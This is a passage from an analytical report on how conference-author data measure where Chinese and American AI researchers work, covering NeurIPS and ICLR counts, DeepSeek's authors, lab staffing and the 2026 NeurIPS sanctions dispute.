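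The decline across all companies is milder. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) found that the share of AI papers funded by industry rose from less than 2 percent in 2015 to more than 11 percent in 2020, then fell to a little under 10 percent, a relative decline of 14 percent. The large companies can now get their work widely cited while relying less on the top conferences.

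*The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) found a similar reversal at five AI conferences, where the share of papers with at least one company author peaked between 2018 and 2021. It suggests that much of what companies still submit may be essentially academic research. If so, even the Google employees in Carnegie China's sample may not train Google's main models.

The NeurIPS sample is a better guide to the people companies will hire to build leading models than to those who build them now. Chinese companies contact students as soon as they publish a paper, so a doctoral student with a NeurIPS paper in 2025 could be working on a frontier model in 2027.

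### Why Peking University replaced Google

Peking University was first in Carnegie China's 2025 ranking of institutions, followed by Tsinghua and KAIST, a South Korean university. Google was first in 2022. The list must rank where researchers work, as Stan says, and not where they studied, because Google awards no degrees. Ma and Yang, however, describe KAIST's place as a measure of "producing" talent.

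MacroPolo ranked institutions by dividing each paper's credit equally among its authors. If five people at Peking University and one at Google wrote a paper, the university would get five-sixths of the credit. A university with hundreds of doctoral students in AI can therefore rank very high even if it has never trained a large model.

Google could also have lost first place without publishing fewer papers. It had more than 175 papers accepted at NeurIPS in 2025, about 3 percent of the total (Google, 2025). The conference had more than doubled in size since 2022, so a company that published the same number of papers there in both years would have lost more than half its share.

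Another count of the same conference put Tsinghua first instead, according to The Wire China, an online magazine. *From Beijing to San Francisco* (Praas, Spanz and colleagues, 2025), an analysis for AI World, a website that maps the AI industry, covered every accepted paper and counted each affiliation when an author had more than one. Carnegie China used only authors with complete career histories. Either difference could be enough to reverse the order of two universities with similar counts.

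Many leading authors now have both a university post and a job at an AI company. Kaiming He, for example, is a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a distinguished scientist at Google DeepMind, according to 凤凰网. Under MacroPolo's rules, the credit would go to whichever of the two appeared in the email address on the paper. Google is no longer first in either count, but neither can show whether its research became weaker.

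### Oral presentations and the top 2 percent

In the past, researchers chosen to give oral presentations differed greatly from the wider group of conference authors. MacroPolo found that only 10 of the 113 researchers whose papers were selected for oral presentation in 2018 were Chinese-born, and all ten were at American institutions or about to join one. For the 2022 oral presenters, roughly the top 2 percent, it called the United States "far and away the leading destination", although China already employed more than a quarter of the authors in MacroPolo's main sample.

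Ma and Yang's main findings for 2025 include no figure for oral presenters, though they could probably produce one quite easily. NeurIPS (2025) lists 87 oral papers. At nearly seven authors each, the average in The Economist's sample, those papers would have about 600 authors, fewer than the 955 people MacroPolo looked up by hand for 2022. But the 87 papers were 0.4 percent of the 21,575 submissions, so their authors would be comparable with the 2019 group (0.5 percent) and much more select than the 2022 group.

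The nearest recent equivalent comes from the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), another leading AI conference. *Tsinghua Tops ICLR 2026*, a summary by SuanNi on a site for AI developers, credits American institutions with 222 oral papers and Chinese ones with 158. Those figures add up to 380, but the conference had only 223 orals, according to Paper Copilot, a site that collects conference statistics. SuanNi seems to have counted a paper once for every institution involved, so a joint paper by Tsinghua and Stanford would add one to each country's total.

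The table compares these counts with Carnegie China's sample and with a much broader count by the data company Digital Science, which 凤凰网 reports.

| Group | China | US | China for every 1 in the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active AI researchers | 51,000 | 14,000 | 3.6 |
| All ICLR 2026 papers, by institution | 40% | 30% | 1.3 |
| NeurIPS 2025 researchers, by place of work | 41% | 34% | 1.2 |
| ICLR 2026 oral papers, by institution | 29% | 40% | 0.7 |

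China's lead shrinks as the group becomes more selective, and the United States is ahead among oral papers. MacroPolo found the same pattern in 2022, though the American lead may be smaller now. The ICLR figures come from a secondhand summary and describe institutions, so they only roughly substitute for tracing the authors. They also don't measure retention, because they don't show where the authors earned their first degrees.

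Counting only oral papers still underrepresents companies that publish little. Google (2026) announced seven orals and more than 95 papers at ICLR, while SuanNi credits ByteDance with 13 orals and 124 papers. Ranking companies by those numbers would put ByteDance ahead of Google in AI research, but the ranking would reflect what the two companies choose to publish more than it would reflect their models. Meta had 14 orals and Microsoft 15, so some large American companies are still well represented at conferences.

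### The people behind DeepSeek's models

A company's own technical papers usually name many of the people who worked on a model, including some who never submit to conferences. Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart of the Hoover Institution and Stanford University used such papers to study DeepSeek. Their first study, in April 2025, covered 223 authors from five papers. Their June 2026 update added the two papers on the V3.2 and V4 models and covered 356 authors, even though its rule for including people was stricter.

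Johnston and Zegart found past affiliations for 271 of the 356. Of these, 145 (53.5 percent) had worked or studied only at Chinese institutions. The share for all 356 could be anywhere from 41 to 65 percent, depending on the careers of the other 85. Thirty-one people appear on all seven papers, and only ten of them are known to have had entirely Chinese careers.

DeepSeek's authors seem to have more foreign experience than Chinese conference authors. The Economist's figures imply that about 84 percent of the Chinese-origin NeurIPS authors working in China attended graduate school there. The DeepSeek study also counts jobs and visiting posts abroad, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that a conference sample understates how much a leading Chinese company relies on people with foreign experience.

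The 80 authors with an American affiliation were the most cited group, with an average of 4,108 citations each. The median for all authors was 681. A few famous researchers can raise an average a lot without affecting the median, so the typical difference is probably smaller than the gap between these two numbers. People with American experience may also be older and have had more time to collect citations. The median for all authors was 249 a year earlier, and much of the increase probably came from the attention DeepSeek's papers received in 2025.

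Of the DeepSeek authors who had moved between countries, 70.3 percent ended up in China. Johnston and Zegart treat this as evidence that the United States has trouble keeping the researchers it trains. But they started with people who had worked on a Chinese company's models, so most of them were bound to be in China. A study of OpenAI's staff would find that almost everyone from China had stayed in America, and would be just as poor a measure of how many return. The same problem affects Johnston and Zegart's finding that time spent in the United States did not predict who went back. That finding also relies on only 13 people who had been there for five years or more.

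### Chinese-educated staff at OpenAI and Meta

Less is known about the staff of American laboratories, and the available figures use different definitions.

| Group | Measure | Share |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 core contributors, 2023 | "Chinese talent" | Nearly 20% |
| GPT-5 contributors | At least one degree from a Chinese university | 15% |
| First 11 researchers named to Meta's Superintelligence Lab | Born in China | 64% |
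| Leaked list of the lab's original members | From China | 50% |
| NeurIPS 2025 authors working in the US | First degree from China | About 36% |

The GPT-4 figure comes from MacroPolo (2023). The Economist calculated the GPT-5 figure. 凤凰网 repeats that figure and the leaked Meta list from Ma's article in The Washington Post. Metz and Tan saw a company memo that named the first 11 recruits to Meta's laboratory. All 11 were immigrants, and seven were born in China.

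Meta's laboratory clearly has a higher share of Chinese researchers than the American part of the conference sample, and OpenAI's GPT-5 team has a lower share. At most 15 percent of GPT-5 contributors have a first degree from China, since the 15 percent figure also includes people who took only a later degree there. This is less than half the share among NeurIPS authors in the United States. The difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5 is too small to show a decline, particularly since the two counts may have defined "Chinese" differently.

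OpenAI may hire fewer Chinese graduates because many of its staff are engineers who went straight from an American university into industry. Some Chinese researchers may also avoid companies whose executives talk about China as an enemy, as the Yao Shunyu who left Anthropic for Google did. Both explanations would apply less to Meta, where employees joke that new members of the AI teams need to know Mandarin.

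### How much the missing researchers could change the results

Including researchers at American companies who don't publish would lower China's retention rate only a little. The full 2025 conference had an estimated 10,100 Chinese-origin authors in China and 4,600 abroad. Adding 1,000 unpublished researchers at American companies would lower the rate from 69 to 68 percent if 15 percent of them were of Chinese origin, as at OpenAI, or to 66 percent if half were, as at Meta. Chinese companies also employ people who don't publish, and including them would raise the rate again.

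China's lead as a place of work is much less secure. By the same kind of estimate, about 10,400 of the conference's authors worked in China and 8,800 in the United States. The United States would match China if it had 1,600 more unpublished researchers of similar quality than China has. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could plausibly account for that difference, so the claim that China now employs the most leading AI researchers is well supported only for researchers who publish.

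The rise in retention since 2022 could be somewhat too large if Chinese-origin researchers at American companies stopped publishing. In 2022, 57 of every 100 Chinese-origin authors worked in China and 32 in the United States. Perhaps 15 of those 32 were at companies, which is roughly the proportion that Sheehan and Zhuang found in 2025. If one in seven of those 15 had since stopped publishing, the measured retention rate would have risen from 57 to 58 percent without anyone moving. If half had stopped, it would have risen to 62 percent.

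The first assumption matches the average decline in industry-funded papers, and the second is probably too pessimistic. This error would account for about 1 of the 12 points, or at most 5. A change of data source could have added up to 5 more. If both errors were that large, they would explain nearly all of the second rise, but nothing suggests that either was.

### The dispute over sanctions in 2026

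Chinese researchers may also stop publishing at NeurIPS for political reasons. On 23 March 2026, the conference's organizers released a handbook that said NeurIPS would not review or publish papers from institutions under American sanctions. It linked to a broad US government database that includes dozens of Chinese organizations, among them the AI companies Megvii and CloudWalk. The Wire China reported that the rule would also have excluded Huawei and SenseTime.

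The China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), a large state-backed body, and the China Computer Federation withdrew funding for people who wanted to attend and called for a boycott. Some Chinese scientists turned down invitations to help oversee the reviews. After four days, NeurIPS reversed the rule and apologized. The organizers said they had meant to apply only a narrower list aimed at drug traffickers and terrorist groups, and blamed a misunderstanding with their lawyers.

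CAST did not change its position. Its *Statement* (2026), dated 27 March, says that the money will go instead to Chinese conferences, or to international ones that respect Chinese scholars' rights. It also says that researchers who apply for CAST's own projects can no longer present papers from NeurIPS 2026 as representative achievements. But CAST still accepts the papers' academic influence if the relevant Chinese societies have evaluated them fairly, and the statement does not bind universities that decide promotions.

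The loss of travel money should have little effect on the Talent Tracker, which counts authors whether or not they attend. The loss of credit could matter more, because career rewards are one reason researchers in China submit to NeurIPS. A Chinese scientist who had helped run the reviewing told The Wire China that many colleagues had decided not to submit because they feared a paper there would look "politically incorrect" and harm their careers. Another researcher was undecided, partly because co-authors at other institutions and companies had different priorities.

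These accounts date from before the May submission deadline, and people who talk about a boycott don't always take part in one. This year's conference is in Sydney, Paris and Atlanta (NeurIPS, 2026), so Chinese authors can present their work without an American visa, but no count of Chinese submissions or acceptances for 2026 seems to have appeared yet.

ICLR provides only indirect evidence. Its April 2026 meeting in Brazil had 1,804 participants from China, second only to the 2,375 from the United States (ICLR, 2026). Chinese researchers had evidently not stopped attending foreign conferences a month after the dispute. However, ICLR had no part in the dispute, and researchers had submitted their papers before the dispute began. ICLR had finished choosing among 19,525 valid submissions by the end of March (ICLR, 2026).

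### What a boycott would do to the next survey

If researchers in China stayed away from NeurIPS while Chinese researchers abroad kept publishing there, China's measured retention rate would fall even if no one left the country. The table starts with Carnegie China's 2025 sample and removes some of the authors who work in China.

| Fall in authors working in China | Retention rate | All authors: in China | All authors: in the US |
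|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 41% | 34% |
| 10 percent | 66% | 38% | 36% |
| 20 percent | 64% | 35% | 37% |
| One-third | 59% | 31% | 40% |
| Half | 52% | 25% | 43% |

A fall of about 16 percent would put the United States back in first place as a place of work, and a fall of one-third would undo most of the rise in retention since 2022. A boycott of either size would probably have a smaller effect than this, because some papers have authors in both countries. If Lin, in Illinois, had written a paper with a former classmate in Hangzhou who refused to submit it, both would disappear from the sample.

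A partial boycott could also change which researchers in China remain in the sample. A professor at a state university who needs credit from CAST has a strong reason to publish elsewhere, while a student who hopes for a postdoc in California still benefits from a NeurIPS paper. Those who remain would then be more likely than before to go abroad, and retention could fall again in a later survey.

The effect may be temporary. CAST's statement applies only to the 2026 conference, and the next round of the Talent Tracker would cover 2028 if Carnegie China keeps to its three-year interval. But CAST has also been asking the organizers of Chinese AI conferences how to make them more competitive, according to The Wire China. If they succeed, more of the best work done in China could appear at conferences that the Talent Tracker does not cover.

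Carnegie China could distinguish the boycott's effect from researchers leaving China by tracing authors at ICLR as well. If retention fell at NeurIPS but held steady at ICLR, the boycott would be the likely cause. If it fell by a similar amount at both, researchers would probably have started to leave.
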